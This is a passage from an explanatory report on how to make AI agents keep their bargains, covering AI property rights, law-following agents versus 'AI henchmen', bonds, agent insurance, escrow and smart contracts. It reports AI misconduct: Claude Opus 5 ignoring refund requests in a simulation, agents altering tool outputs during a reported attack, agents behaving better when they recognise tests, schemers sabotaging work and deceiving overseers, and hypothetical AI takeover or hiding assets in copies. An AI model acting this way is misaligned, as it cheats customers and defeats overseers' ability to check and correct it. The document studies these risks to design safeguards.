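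Property rights would also protect people who deal with an AI system. Salib and Goldstein recall that the Portuguese Inquisition took all the assets of the merchants it convicted. Anyone who had lent to those merchants lost the money, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchants. A customer who is owed a refund from an AI system's account faces much the same risk as those lenders if the provider may empty the account whenever it likes.

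Salib and Goldstein's larger aim is to prevent violent conflict between humans and AI systems, although they accept that no court could enforce a promise not to attack. In their model of a world without AI rights, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Once enough small, enforceable trades outweigh the gain from a surprise attack, attacking is better only if the other side also attacks.

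Peace and war are then both stable outcomes, so each side needs reason to believe that the other will choose peace. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while people can still control AI systems and take everything they produce. People who shared the proceeds at that stage would be giving up something they could have kept, which would make their intention to cooperate more believable.

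### Whether people will have anything to sell

The argument fails if AI systems no longer gain from trading with people. Salib and Goldstein concede that trade in resources alone would end once the resources had changed hands. After that, trade would continue only if human labour were worth buying. They think it could be, because of comparative advantage, even if AI systems were better at every task.

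In their example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but she would lose $500 in fees by doing the work herself, so she hires the accountant. Likewise, an AI system whose goal is to find prime numbers, and which has a limited supply of chips, might pay people to maintain its servers so that it can use every chip for mathematics.

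This works only if the AI system is short of something people can live without, such as advanced chips. Salib and Goldstein write that if the scarce resource were energy, which people need, the system would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a decent wage. The lawyer would not pay the accountant more than $500, and an AI system would not pay a person more than the value of the chip time her work saved. If a repair would use $2 of chip time and takes a person four hours, the most she can earn is 50 cents an hour. Salib and Goldstein think this trade could make people very wealthy, but that would require chip time to be extremely valuable. If chips became cheaper, or robots needed less computation for the same repair, the wage would fall and the AI system would have less reason to keep the peace.

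### Wealth, power and copies

An AI system with the right to earn money and own property might use its wealth to buy weapons, political influence or the means to make itself more capable. Salib and Goldstein reply that such rights increase the danger only if the system starts out strong enough to threaten people but too weak to defeat them without serious losses. The system must also use its rights to gain so much power that it would no longer risk much in a fight or benefit from trade. They argue that rights make little difference to the danger from weaker systems, which people can control anyway, or from stronger ones, which nothing would restrain.

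The benefit of rights depends largely on what the systems in between would do without them. In the model, they would almost certainly attack, so rights can only delay or prevent a conflict. Someone who expects monitoring and the threat of shutdown to restrain most such systems would see less benefit in rights and worry more about the wealth that rights allow AI systems to accumulate.

Even if rights prevent war, growing AI power could make the terms of peace worse for people. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which a war would destroy 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each can expect 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40 per cent. But if the AI side's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it could expect 72 per cent from fighting, and people could keep at most 28 per cent without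 giving it a reason to attack.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights to limit this power. The duties would forbid an AI system to improve its own capabilities without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and might require it to report how it used its computing power. Since a violation might cause no immediate harm, they would base the penalty on how much it helped the system gain uncontrollable power. They also suggest that people keep a way to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AI systems more than humans.

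They would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves, because copies could soon outnumber people and coordinate with one another. A ban would be hard to enforce if nobody could tell one system from another. Copying also weakens the argument that ownership would act as a deterrent. A system that expected to lose a lawsuit could transfer its money to a copy and leave its own account empty. Courts can reverse such transfers between people, but only when they can find out who received the money.

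Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights may do an AI system more harm than good if it makes foolish bargains, as they say today's systems sometimes do. They compare this to the problem of children, who can cancel their contracts in most American states. The same protection would be awkward for an AI system, because the other side could not rely on the promises of a system that could cancel at will.

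## AI agents designed to follow the law

Courts influence an AI agent mainly by holding someone else liable for what it does. A different approach is to build agents that refuse to break the law, whether or not anyone would punish them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents and, at least in some settings, require the people who build and use these agents to make sure they obey. A law-following AI works loyally for its principal but refuses illegal orders, and it does not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones.

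Earlier proposals for law-following AI had programmers translate statutes into code, which works better for a speed limit than for a duty to act reasonably. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have removed this obstacle because they can read laws as written, and that future agents should be able to track changes in the law and consult a lawyer on hard questions. They are writing about agents that could do anything an expert can do at a computer. They think the case for requiring such agents to follow the law is strongest in government work, where legal immunities make lawsuits a weak deterrent, and are unsure when the requirement should extend to private agents.

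### Duties without rights

A legal person has both rights and duties, but the law can separate the two. It protects children and people in comas while expecting less of them than of most adults, or nothing at all. O'Keefe and colleagues see no contradiction in the reverse, an entity with duties and no rights, which they call a legal actor. The law treats a legal actor's actions as its own, and a court can ask whether they violated a duty. O'Keefe and colleagues think that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder, and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

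Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems rights and property so that courts have something to take from them. A legal actor, by contrast, can have duties without rights or property. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the historical precedent for duties without rights is slavery, and they ask whether societies could withhold rights from AI agents indefinitely once the agents became important to the economy.

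Many duties depend on what someone knew or intended, which is partly why investors may have nobody to sue over the fraudulent forecast in Kolt's start-up example. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could infer an agent's knowledge and intent from its instructions, the information it received and its written reasoning. Alternatively, a legislature could define an offence for AI agents that has no mental element. Making a false statement to obtain property would then be an offence if a reasonable person with the same information would have expected the harm.

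Either way, the agent that wrote the forecast would have broken a duty of its own. An agent without property cannot compensate the investors, so the duty is more useful as a design standard. A developer can train an agent not to make false statements to investors, and a regulator can test whether the training worked.

### The bad man and the henchman

In an 1897 essay, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for an agent that takes this view on its principal's behalf. A henchman breaks the law whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. It still obeys laws that aren't worth the risk of breaking, like a drug smuggler who obeys traffic laws because being stopped would harm him far more than speeding would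 help him.

A henchman keeps a bargain when g ≤ p(S + V), where the losses are its principal's rather than its own. An agent could instead follow what the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, in which a person treats a rule as a standard for guiding and judging conduct. Scholars dispute whether an AI system can hold a point of view, but O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal only requires it to act like someone who does. Such an agent keeps a bargain it treats as binding even when the inequality fails. In the earlier prepayment example, the expected loss was smaller than the gain, so a henchman would keep the money without doing the work. An agent that treated the duty as binding would do the work even if the expected loss were zero.

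Designing an AI agent to follow the law avoids two weaknesses of penalties. The agent doesn't need a bank account or reputation of its own, and the enforcer doesn't have to be capable of catching it. When Claude Opus 5 ignored refund requests in Andon Labs' simulation, it reasoned much like Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only because of what breaking it would bring on him.

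Penalties may also deter AI henchmen less than they deter human criminals. A human accomplice may inform on his employer in exchange for a lighter sentence, but a henchman has no such selfish motive. Its memory may be erasable, and it can work across borders. It might hide its crimes from its principal, who could then plausibly deny knowing about them. All of this lowers p. People would also want henchmen, because a principal loses something whenever an agent refuses to break the law.

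O'Keefe and colleagues therefore consider liability for developing, possessing, deploying or using a henchman, and tests that an agent must pass before it can do high-stakes work. They also suggest that if a henchman induces a person to accept a disadvantageous contract, the law could let that person cancel it. This would help a customer who had agreed to a bad deal and could show that a henchman had arranged it, but it would do little for a customer with a fair contract whose chairs were never delivered.

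### Breaking a contract lawfully

An AI agent designed to follow the law would not necessarily keep its bargains. O'Keefe and colleagues count breach of contract among the violations an agent could commit, but they think it most important that agents obey the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and basic tort law. Breach is usually not a crime, and the usual remedy is money, so many lawyers regard a contract as a choice between performing and paying damages. Holmes took this view, describing a legal duty as nothing but a prediction of what a court will do to someone who fails to perform it.

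Suppose the café owner has paid $10,000 for her 200 chairs, which are worth $12,000 to her. In April, a hotel offers the furniture company $15,000 for the same chairs. If the company sells them to the hotel, refunds the $10,000 and pays the café owner $2,000 in damages, it ends up with $13,000 instead of $10,000. The café owner gets $12,000, the full value of the chairs to her. Economists call this an efficient breach, because the company gains and she loses nothing. An agent that obeyed the law, understood this way, would sell to the hotel.

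The argument depends on her receiving the full $12,000. She may end up with less if she needs a lawyer or can't prove what an empty terrace cost her. If she gets only her refund, the company gains $5,000 from the breach, but $2,000 of that gain is money she lost.

A law-following agent would still help a human who contracts with it, even if it were willing to pay damages instead of performing. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the philosopher David Luban's distinction between Holmes's bad man and a "very bad man", who breaks a contract, refuses to pay and obstructs attempts to collect. On this reading, an AI henchman is closer to the very bad man. A law-following agent would not forge delivery records, lie to a court or move money to a copy of itself to escape a judgment, because laws other than contract law forbid all of these. It also would not make a promise it already intended to break, which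 is fraud in many places.

In the goods game, the contract works only if p is at least two thirds. If the buyer's agent reports its own breach and pays what it owes, p is close to 1. The buyer then gets about 2 by cheating and 3 by performing, so the contract may work even if the courts could not have enforced it.

But an agent might make a promise sincerely and later prefer to pay damages rather than keep it. That may be acceptable in a contract for chairs, but it is much less so for a promise to keep a medical file secret, since no payment can make the file secret again.

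### What an agent would need to be told

An agent that was to honour its bargains as well as obey the law would need further instructions, perhaps along these lines:

1. Do what you promised, and do not treat paying damages as an alternative unless the contract offers one.
2. Do this even if your principal now tells you to break the promise and pay.
3. If the wording is unclear, use the meaning that the other side could reasonably have relied on when it agreed.
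4. If you cannot lawfully perform, tell the other side at once, keep the records and pay what you owe without waiting for a lawsuit.

The first instruction still allows the sale to the hotel if the parties plan for it. The contract could let the company cancel before 15 April by returning the café owner's money and paying her $2,000. Cancelling on those terms would keep the bargain.

The second is harder to reconcile with loyalty to the principal. As O'Keefe and colleagues describe the law of agency, agents have a duty to obey only lawful instructions, and need not obey those that may expose them to legal sanctions. But when a sales agent makes a contract for a company, the company normally owes any damages. A loyal, law-following agent should therefore probably obey an order to cancel the chairs and pay compensation. The agent could refuse only if, before the café owner paid, the company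 had given up its right to issue such an order. Even then, a company that could edit the agent's instructions or replace the agent could break the promise. The café owner is safe only if the agent controls the chairs or the money and the company cannot take that control back.

O'Keefe had already connected lawless agents with broken agreements in a 2022 series of posts, also called *Law-Following AI*. The later article cites one of them, "Lawless AI Agents Undermine Stabilizing Agreements", when it suggests that law-following agents could make private contracts and treaties cheaper to enforce.

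Suppose two rival companies agree not to train AI systems above a certain size. Each relies partly on the other's employees, some of whom would refuse to help break the agreement or would report a breach. If the companies replace those employees with agents that obey any order, p falls for both, and the agreement may collapse. Agents that refused to take part in a breach would restore some of the lost protection, but agents that treated damages as an acceptable substitute for compliance would not, because each company wants the other to stay below the limit, and money would not undo the training of a larger system.

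### What tests have measured

An agent cannot reliably obey a law that it misunderstands. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2 per cent of the time on LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, but language models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2 per cent of the time. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher on LegalBench than GPT-3.5. In law school exams, GPT-3.5 earned no grade above a B in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. If this progress continues, ignorance of the law seems unlikely to remain the main obstacle to building agents that follow it.

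It is harder to measure whether agents obey the law than whether they know it. Anthropic and OpenAI have instructed their models to avoid illegal activity, but O'Keefe and colleagues consider it unclear how well the models comply. They cite OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4.5 from early 2025, in which the model refused between 85 and 99 per cent of the requests it should have refused and complied with between 71 and 85 per cent of acceptable ones. Few businesses would want an agent that refused a fifth of their lawful instructions.

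Such tests show whether a model recognises an improper request, but they reveal little about how an agent given a proper request will act if it discovers, midway through a long task, that it could profit by breaking a promise. An agent that keeps its promise in 99 per cent of 50,000 deals still breaks it in 500, and a customer would want to know whether those were random errors or the 500 most profitable opportunities to cheat.

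Katalina Hernandez Delgado examines whether alignment to law is technically feasible in a 2025 paper on the proposal's legal foundations and technical constraints. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that developers do not yet know how to make an AI system reliably obey any particular set of constraints, and that capable systems may deceive the people overseeing them. Ordinary flaws in testing can also inflate scores. Lawfare warns that test questions may leak into a model's training data, fail to represent real cases, or reward tricks that improve the score without improving behaviour.

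### Whose law, and whose reading of it

The workshop, held in Cambridge in August 2025, brought together more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related fields. One difficulty they discussed is that law varies from place to place, so a good score on questions about American law is weak evidence that an agent will follow the law when it trades in Singapore. A contract can name the governing law, but the agent must still interpret it. Lawfare asks whether a law-following AI should follow the words of the law, as a textualist would, or their purpose, as a purposivist would. If the furniture company promises delivery "to the café's address by 1 May" and its driver leaves the chairs outside a locked door at midnight on 30 April, the two approaches might give different answers about whether the company kept its promise.

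An agent could instead predict what a court would decide. O'Keefe and colleagues find this approach attractive but incomplete, because some legal questions are unlikely ever to reach a court. Small consumer promises raise a similar problem, since if nobody will sue over $10, the agent has to predict how a court would rule if somebody did. A capable agent might also predict, correctly, that it would win by hiding evidence or bribing the judge. O'Keefe and colleagues would exclude such influence from the prediction. They compare this to a case where a federal court has to predict how a state's highest court would rule. The federal court could not properly base its prediction on a state judge's willingness to take bribes.

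Strict obedience can be unwelcome too. Lawfare notes that people often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic laws, and that automation can enforce rules more aggressively than legislators intended. Contracts also contain many terms that were not meant to be enforced so strictly. A human clerk might waive the penalty for a payment that arrived an hour late, while an agent told to follow every term could charge it every time. O'Keefe and colleagues do not think agents should obey every law perfectly, but they leave open how much legal risk an agent may take.

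They also worry about who would control how agents interpret the law. If all law-following agents adopted each new ruling, a single judge could change the behaviour of millions of them at once, even if the ruling was mistaken. They suggest sending disputes about the law governing such agents to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

### How the other side could tell

A buyer benefits from a seller's law-following agent only if she can tell it from one that would break the law for the seller. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving agents IDs that certify a minimum score on tests of law-following. Government agents could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked one, and specialised chips might run only certified agents. The café owner's software could make the same check before she paid. She would then have to trust whoever ran the tests, and the certificate would have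 to cover the agent's current instructions and tools as well as its neural network.

She would learn less from the agent's record of past deals than she might expect. When p(S + V) is greater than g, a breach is unprofitable, so a henchman and a law-following agent both keep their promises. They behave differently only when a breach is profitable, which is often when the victim cannot detect or prove it. An agent with a thousand satisfied customers may never have made a deal in which a breach was profitable.

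An agent may be genuinely disposed to keep its promises, or may keep them only when breaking them seems unprofitable or risky. To tell which, a tester would have to make a breach seem profitable and safe, then secretly observe what the agent does. More capable agents are more likely to recognise such a test, so a genuine disposition becomes harder for others to confirm as capability grows, even if the disposition does not weaken.

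## Escrow, bonds and insurance

A buyer who cannot tell whether an agent will keep its promise can ask that money be set aside before the deal. If a café owner buying chairs from a furniture company pays her $10,000 into escrow, she can get it back when the chairs don't arrive, without suing for a refund or hunting for the company's bank account. A bond ties up the seller's money instead of the buyer's. Both need a holder whom the two sides trust and someone to decide whether the chairs arrived.

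### How large a bond must be

In the condition for keeping a promise, g ≤ p(S + V), S is the sum that the punisher can take. If that is only a bond, B, then B replaces S, and solving for it gives

B ≥ g/p − V

In the earlier prepayment example, the gain g was 100, the chance of punishment p was 0.8 and the later business at stake V was 40, so the smallest sufficient bond is 100/0.8 − 40 = 85. The customer could collect only 50. If she could collect that 50 as well as the bond, a bond of 35 would be enough.

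The bond has to grow quickly as breaches become harder to prove. With the same gain and the same later business, the smallest sufficient bond is 60 if punishment is certain, 160 if the chance of punishment is one in two, and 960 if it is one in ten. Depositing money in advance also raises p somewhat, because the winner of a dispute no longer has to collect from the loser. Suppose the earlier p of 0.8 was the product of a 90 per cent chance of proving the breach and an 89 per cent chance of collecting afterwards. A bond makes collection certain, so p rises to 0.9 and the smallest sufficient bond falls to 71.

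The economist Steven Shavell analysed parties that cannot pay what they owe in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). They take too little care because they cannot lose more than they own, and they have little reason to insure against the rest. In 2005 he compared two remedies. Requiring parties to hold a minimum amount of assets makes them more careful but keeps out anyone who cannot raise the money, including careful people. Compulsory insurance lets those people in, but it reliably improves care only if the insurer can observe how careful each party is.

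A bond large enough to deter a breach may be larger than the harm. When the hotel offers $15,000 for the café owner's chairs, the company gains $5,000 by selling to the hotel, while she loses $2,000 beyond her refund. If the company is certain to forfeit its bond if it breaches, and expects no later business from her, a $2,000 bond compensates her fully, but the company still gains $3,000 by selling to the hotel and paying her. The bond must be at least $5,000 to remove the company's gain from the breach.

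If she received the whole $5,000, she would have $15,000 when the chairs failed to arrive but only chairs worth $12,000 when they did, so she would have a reason to give the driver the wrong address. The economist Oliver Williamson considered this problem in *Credible Commitments* (1983), an article on how firms use "hostages" to support trade. A good hostage is something its owner would hate to lose and its holder has little reason to keep. The café owner and the company could come close to this by agreeing that, if the bond were forfeited, she would receive $2,000 and a charity would receive the rest.

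### A bond that software can settle

Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, built a bond for AI agents. Despite the name, there is no insurer, and the agent's provider puts up its own money. The steps are these:

1. The provider registers a promise, such as that an email assistant will write only to addresses on a list. It sets a payout for a violation, perhaps 0.1 ether (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), and deposits a reserve of, say, 1 ether in a smart contract. The contract stores fingerprints of the rule and the list, so the provider cannot quietly change them.
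2. Software in the agent's harness, the program that connects a language model to its tools, records each tool call, its result and any permission the user gave. After each record, it signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the user. It also posts fingerprints to the blockchain at intervals. The log itself stays with the provider because it may contain private data.
3. A user who notices a violation files a challenge and posts a bond of her own. The contract sets her payout aside from the reserve.
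4. The provider has three days to send the log to a verifier, which compares it with the fingerprints and runs the registered rule on it.
5. If the log shows a violation, the user receives the payout and gets her bond back. If it doesn't, the provider receives her bond. If the provider sends no log or an altered one, the user wins.

Under the last rule, a customer who has only a screenshot, like the café owner, does not lose just because the provider withholds the log.

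Hua and colleagues filed 16 test challenges on Base, a live network built on Ethereum. All six challenges to actions the user had approved failed, and all eight to forbidden actions or altered logs succeeded. In the last two tests, the provider deleted a forbidden action from the log before posting any fingerprint of it. The challenge failed without the user's signed fingerprint and succeeded with it. Filing cost about half a cent and the verdict about a fifth of a cent. The payouts were much smaller than these fees, so the tests show that the mechanism works, but not that it would withstand someone with money to gain.

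### What the detection rates imply

Hua and colleagues also tested how often their rules caught violations in recorded runs of AI agents. The runs came from AgentDojo, which tests agents against hidden instructions from attackers; τ³-bench, in which agents serve the customers of an airline and a shop; and ClawsBench, in which they do office work. Some runs used ordinary records. In others, the harness also recorded in a fixed format details such as the user's approval of an exact action, rather than leaving them in the conversation. The bonds below assume that a violation gains 100, that there is no later business, and that someone challenges every violation.

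| Test | Detected with ordinary records | Bond needed | Detected with structured records | Bond needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 93.4% | 107 | not tested | – |
| τ³-bench | 17.9% | 559 | 59.9% | 167 |
| ClawsBench | 37.5% | 267 | 37.5% | 267 |
| All runs with violations | 63.6% | 157 | 79.8% | 125 |

The overall rates look better than most customers could expect, because 427 of the 709 runs with violations come from AgentDojo. Violations there are easy to check, since they usually involve sending something to a recipient who isn't on a list. The 79.8 per cent figure counts AgentDojo at its original rate. Customer service is closer to the bargains people make with sales agents, and with ordinary records the bond there would have to be more than five times the gain.

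The ClawsBench figures come from only eight runs, and three language models labeled which runs contained violations. People found five violations in a sample of 30, and the models had flagged one of them.

The rules also raised false alarms in 6.7 per cent of the runs without violations, or 7.4 per cent with structured records. In one, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the rule flagged the email because the address was not on the approved list. If f is the false-alarm rate, a provider whose agent keeps the promise still expects to lose fB, compared with pB if the agent breaks it. With no later business, the smallest sufficient bond is therefore g/(p − f), which raises the overall figures from 157 to 176, and from 125 to 138 with structured records.

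In practice p would be lower, because a user can't challenge a violation she hasn't noticed. If users notice only half, the bond doubles from 157 to 314, even before allowing for false alarms. These runs also mostly tested whether rules catch agents that make mistakes or fall for an attack. An agent that wanted to cheat could choose a violation that the log would not reveal. Hua and colleagues note that a rule can require approval for the exact text of a computer command, but cannot check what the command did.

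### Trusting the log

The scheme assumes that the blockchain works, the verifier is honest and the provider correctly installs the recording software at every point where the agent uses a tool. It also assumes that the agent cannot alter the harness, bypass the recorder or forge a user's approval. The assumptions about recording matter most, because the fingerprints can prove that nobody changed the log after the software wrote it, but not that the log was accurate to begin with.

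Hua and colleagues themselves give a reason to doubt this. They cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tools returned. If an agent can do that before the result reaches the recorder, the software will sign a false record. Remote attestation could show that the recorder was running unaltered, but not that the information it received was accurate.

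A dishonest provider could also drain its own reserve. If it found a reliable way to trigger a violation, it could do so in its own sessions and collect the payouts before its customers filed claims. Hua and colleagues point out that everyone would see the empty reserve and that the provider's reputation would suffer, but this does little to protect customers if the provider already planned to leave the market.

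### Repairs and challenge periods

Reversing some harms costs less than compensating for them. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a scheme in which an agent's operator posts a bond before the agent acts and registers how to reverse a mistake, which losses count and how to calculate the payout. If the agent deletes too many rows from a customer's database, software first restores what it can from a saved copy. A formula then sets a payment of up to $1,000 based on the rows still missing and the downtime. If the evidence is incomplete, the case goes to arbitrators. The scheme excludes data leaks and irreversible transfers because nobody can repair them or reliably limit the loss in advance.

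In a simulation of database failures, the scheme reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8 per cent compared with permission checks and repairs alone. Escrow run by a single company with the same payout formula achieved the same reduction. The blockchain changed only whom the parties had to trust to hold the money and pay it out, and the simulation did not measure how much that change was worth.

A straightforward claim succeeds unless someone disputes it during a challenge period. A challenger posts a bond, wins the claimant's bond if the claim is false and loses her own if it is true. If both bonds are $100 and checking the claim costs $10, a challenge is worthwhile only if she is at least 55 per cent sure that the claim is false. With $10 bonds and the same checking cost, she would have to be certain. Small false claims may therefore go unchallenged. When Bindschaedler and colleagues combined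 inflated claims with no challengers, losses rose to about five times their usual level.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes, but does not test, a challenge period for the work itself. An agent deposits a stake before it starts. The work counts as successful unless the client challenges it within the period by posting a matching bond. If software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides whether the agent gets its stake back. An error found after the period ends affects only the agent's reputation. In the formula, the agent can then still lose V but not B, so it gains by hiding a fault until the period ends. A longer period makes this harder but ties up the stake for longer.

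The schemes also differ in who loses by doing nothing. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, a client who stays silent accepts the work, whereas under Bindschaedler and colleagues' scheme, an operator who doesn't dispute a claim may lose part of its bond. A person dealing with an agent that completes thousands of tasks an hour would probably need the second kind of rule, or software that checks the work for her. The matching bond is a further obstacle, because the café owner would have to put up $10,000 of her own to challenge an agent that had staked $10,000.

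### Insurance for agents

With insurance, a provider doesn't have to lock up the full amount in advance. The provider, or the business using the agent, pays a premium, and the insurer pays if something goes wrong, even if the business couldn't afford to. Armilla AI (2026) advertises cover of up to $25 million per organisation, including for autonomous agents. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

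Bacudo (2026), in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms*, describes a policy for small US firms whose AI agents exceed their authority or act without a required approval. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* gives 1 January 2027 as the date the policy becomes available, and lists misdirected payments and runaway usage charges among the losses it may cover.

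Older policies are a less certain source of payment because, according to Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script*, it is far from clear whether an agent's autonomous act would trigger existing cyber insurance. Insurance Business' *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* describes a newer product that combines a cyber policy with an AI policy and sets out in advance how each applies to a loss that involves both.

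Insurance protects the customer, but it can make a breach cheaper for the provider. Suppose a policy replaces the bond of 85 in the earlier example, and the provider pays only the first 10 of any claim. The provider's expected loss from a breach is then 0.8 × (10 + 40) = 40, well below the gain of 100. The insurer can restore some of the deterrent by charging more for agents that are likely to break promises, if it can identify them. Fortune (2025) describes an attempt to do this by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which offers cover alongside a technical standard and independent audits. The auditors try to make an agent fail, and the price of cover reflects how safe the agent is. Such audits work less well on an agent that recognises them and behaves better while they last.

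Insurers also depend on different customers having losses at different times. PYMNTS's *Is the Enterprise Insurance Market Agentic AI’s Hidden Ceiling?* warns that because many businesses use the same models, one failure could produce thousands of claims at once. Bonds are also vulnerable to simultaneous failures. In the simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a reserve of ten times the maximum payout fully covered eight failures at once but not sixteen.

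Specialist insurers estimate that the largest AI companies could face liabilities in the tens, if not hundreds, of billions of dollars, according to Hindustan Times. Munich Re's $50 million limit would cover 0.5% of a $10 billion loss. The head of the AI insurer Testudo told the newspaper that cover on the scale these companies want does not exist.

### Paying an AI system later

An AI system with no property cannot post a bond, but people can promise it a reward and withhold the reward until they know whether the system kept its side of the bargain. This works like a bond, because the system forfeits the reward if it cheats.

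Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes deals with AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to have much chance of taking power. The AI company would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the system's interests. In exchange, the system would stop sabotaging its work, reveal security flaws or show how it had been deceiving people. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people had better tools for judging whether the system had cooperated. The system and the trustees would then decide how to spend it, as long as the spending did no harm.

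The system would have to trust the foundation, and courts might struggle to hold the foundation to such an unusual purpose. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo describes an alternative that came out of a discussion with the law professor Gabriel Weil. The AI company would sign contracts with several people whom the system trusted. Each would publicly recommend that AI systems work for the company, and the company would pay each person if the system complied. These people would promise the system that they would spend the money as it asked. A court could enforce the company's contracts with them, but not their promise to the system.

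A reward has to be larger if the system doubts that people will pay it. If W is the reward and r is the chance that people will pay it, the system keeps its promise when rW ≥ g/p − V. For a gain (g) of 100, a detection chance (p) of 0.8 and no later business (V = 0), the reward must be at least 125 if the system fully trusts the promise and 250 if it thinks the chance of payment is 50%. Redwood Research accepts that a larger offer can make up for some doubt, but warns that an implausibly large one may be less believable. A commenter on Nardo's proposal raised the harder problem that the system may be unable to tell whether the contracts exist or the company has faked the evidence for them.

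Waiting for better tools raises the chance of detection, but it also makes the reward less valuable to a system that prefers to be rewarded soon. If waiting doubled the chance of detection and the system discounted the future at 10 per cent a year, a delay of about seven years would cancel the benefit. A system capable of seizing power might also gain far more from breaking the deal than anyone could offer. Redwood Research therefore concentrates on systems with at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control over the future.

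### The cost of a deposit and who bears the loss

The agent in the earlier example could wrongly keep $10 from each of 50,000 customers. If p is 0.8 and there is no later business to lose, each deal needs a bond of $12.50, for a total of $625,000. At 5 per cent interest, keeping that much on deposit costs $31,250 a year. A provider could save money by depositing only a tenth of the total, $62,500, which would still deter a single breach. But if the agent cheated every customer at once, it would gain $500,000 and the provider would lose at most $62,500. Customers who check the reserve therefore also need to know how many other promises it backs.

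Even a large deposit cannot undo some breaches, such as the leak of a medical file. If a breach would leave nobody able to detect it or confiscate the bond, the agent has zero probability of losing the bond, so no bond of any size can deter the breach.

When the provider pays the deposit, as in Hua and colleagues' scheme, the agent may not care about losing it, just as the retailer's stock-ordering agent may not care if the retailer is fined. To influence the agent directly, the bond would have to be something the agent valued, perhaps computing time, which Redwood Research's trustees could buy for it. Someone would first have to find out what the agent valued, and an agent that expected to lose whatever it named would have a reason to lie.

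## Smart contracts and machine-checked agreements

Escrow needs someone to hold the money, and that holder may be slow, expensive or dishonest. A smart contract does the same job without giving any one person control of the money. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, describes a smart contract as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court in one, and thinks AI agents need it because nobody can shame or imprison them.

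### How a program holds money

A blockchain is a shared record of balances and programs, and many computers each keep a copy. On Ethereum, an escrow payment works roughly like this:

1. A developer publishes the contract's code, which gets an address that can hold money.
2. The buyer signs an instruction that sends her money to that address. No password or secret key can now move it. Only the code can.
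3. Someone sends a signed instruction to run part of the code, such as the part that releases the payment.
4. One computer runs the code and proposes the new balances. The others run the same code on the same inputs and reject the proposal if their results differ.

An operator who tried to redirect the payment would therefore fail unless most of the others cooperated. This protection also means that the code cannot look anything up, because if each computer fetched a web page, some might receive a different version and produce a different result. The contract can use only what is already on the blockchain and what somebody sends to it.

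### One job, from deposit to payment

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a proposed Ethereum standard for escrow when hiring AI agents. For example, the café owner could use it to hire an agent to translate her menu into four languages for $200.

1. She creates a job that names the agent, a deadline and an evaluator, who alone can approve the finished work.
2. She and the agent agree on the price, and she pays $200 into the contract in a digital currency.
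3. The agent translates the menu and submits a fingerprint of the file. The file itself reaches her some other way.
4. If the evaluator approves the work, the contract pays the agent. If the evaluator rejects it, the contract returns the $200 to her.
5. If the evaluator has done neither by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund.

With an independent evaluator, the café owner can't take the translation and then decide not to pay. But Crapis and colleagues also allow the buyer to be the evaluator. The café owner could then read the translated menu, reject it and get her money back, which is the outcome in the goods game where the buyer gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. The same thing happens if the evaluator does nothing, because the buyer gets a refund at the deadline even if the work is perfect.

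According to EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents*, one blockchain can restrict the buyer and evaluator roles to verified humans. This restriction makes it harder for one person to pose as several people, but it doesn't show that the evaluator is competent or independent of the buyer.

The evaluator can also be a program. In Xu's example, one agent hires another to do a computation. The second agent submits a cryptographic proof that it did the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays without anyone having to judge the result. This works for a calculation, but there is no such proof that a French customer would understand the menu.

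### What the code cannot reach

A smart contract controls only what someone has deposited in it. It cannot deliver chairs, empty a bank account or make an agent delete a file. In the condition g ≤ p(S + V), the contract can add at most the deposit to S, and p is close to 1 only for breaches that the blockchain records.

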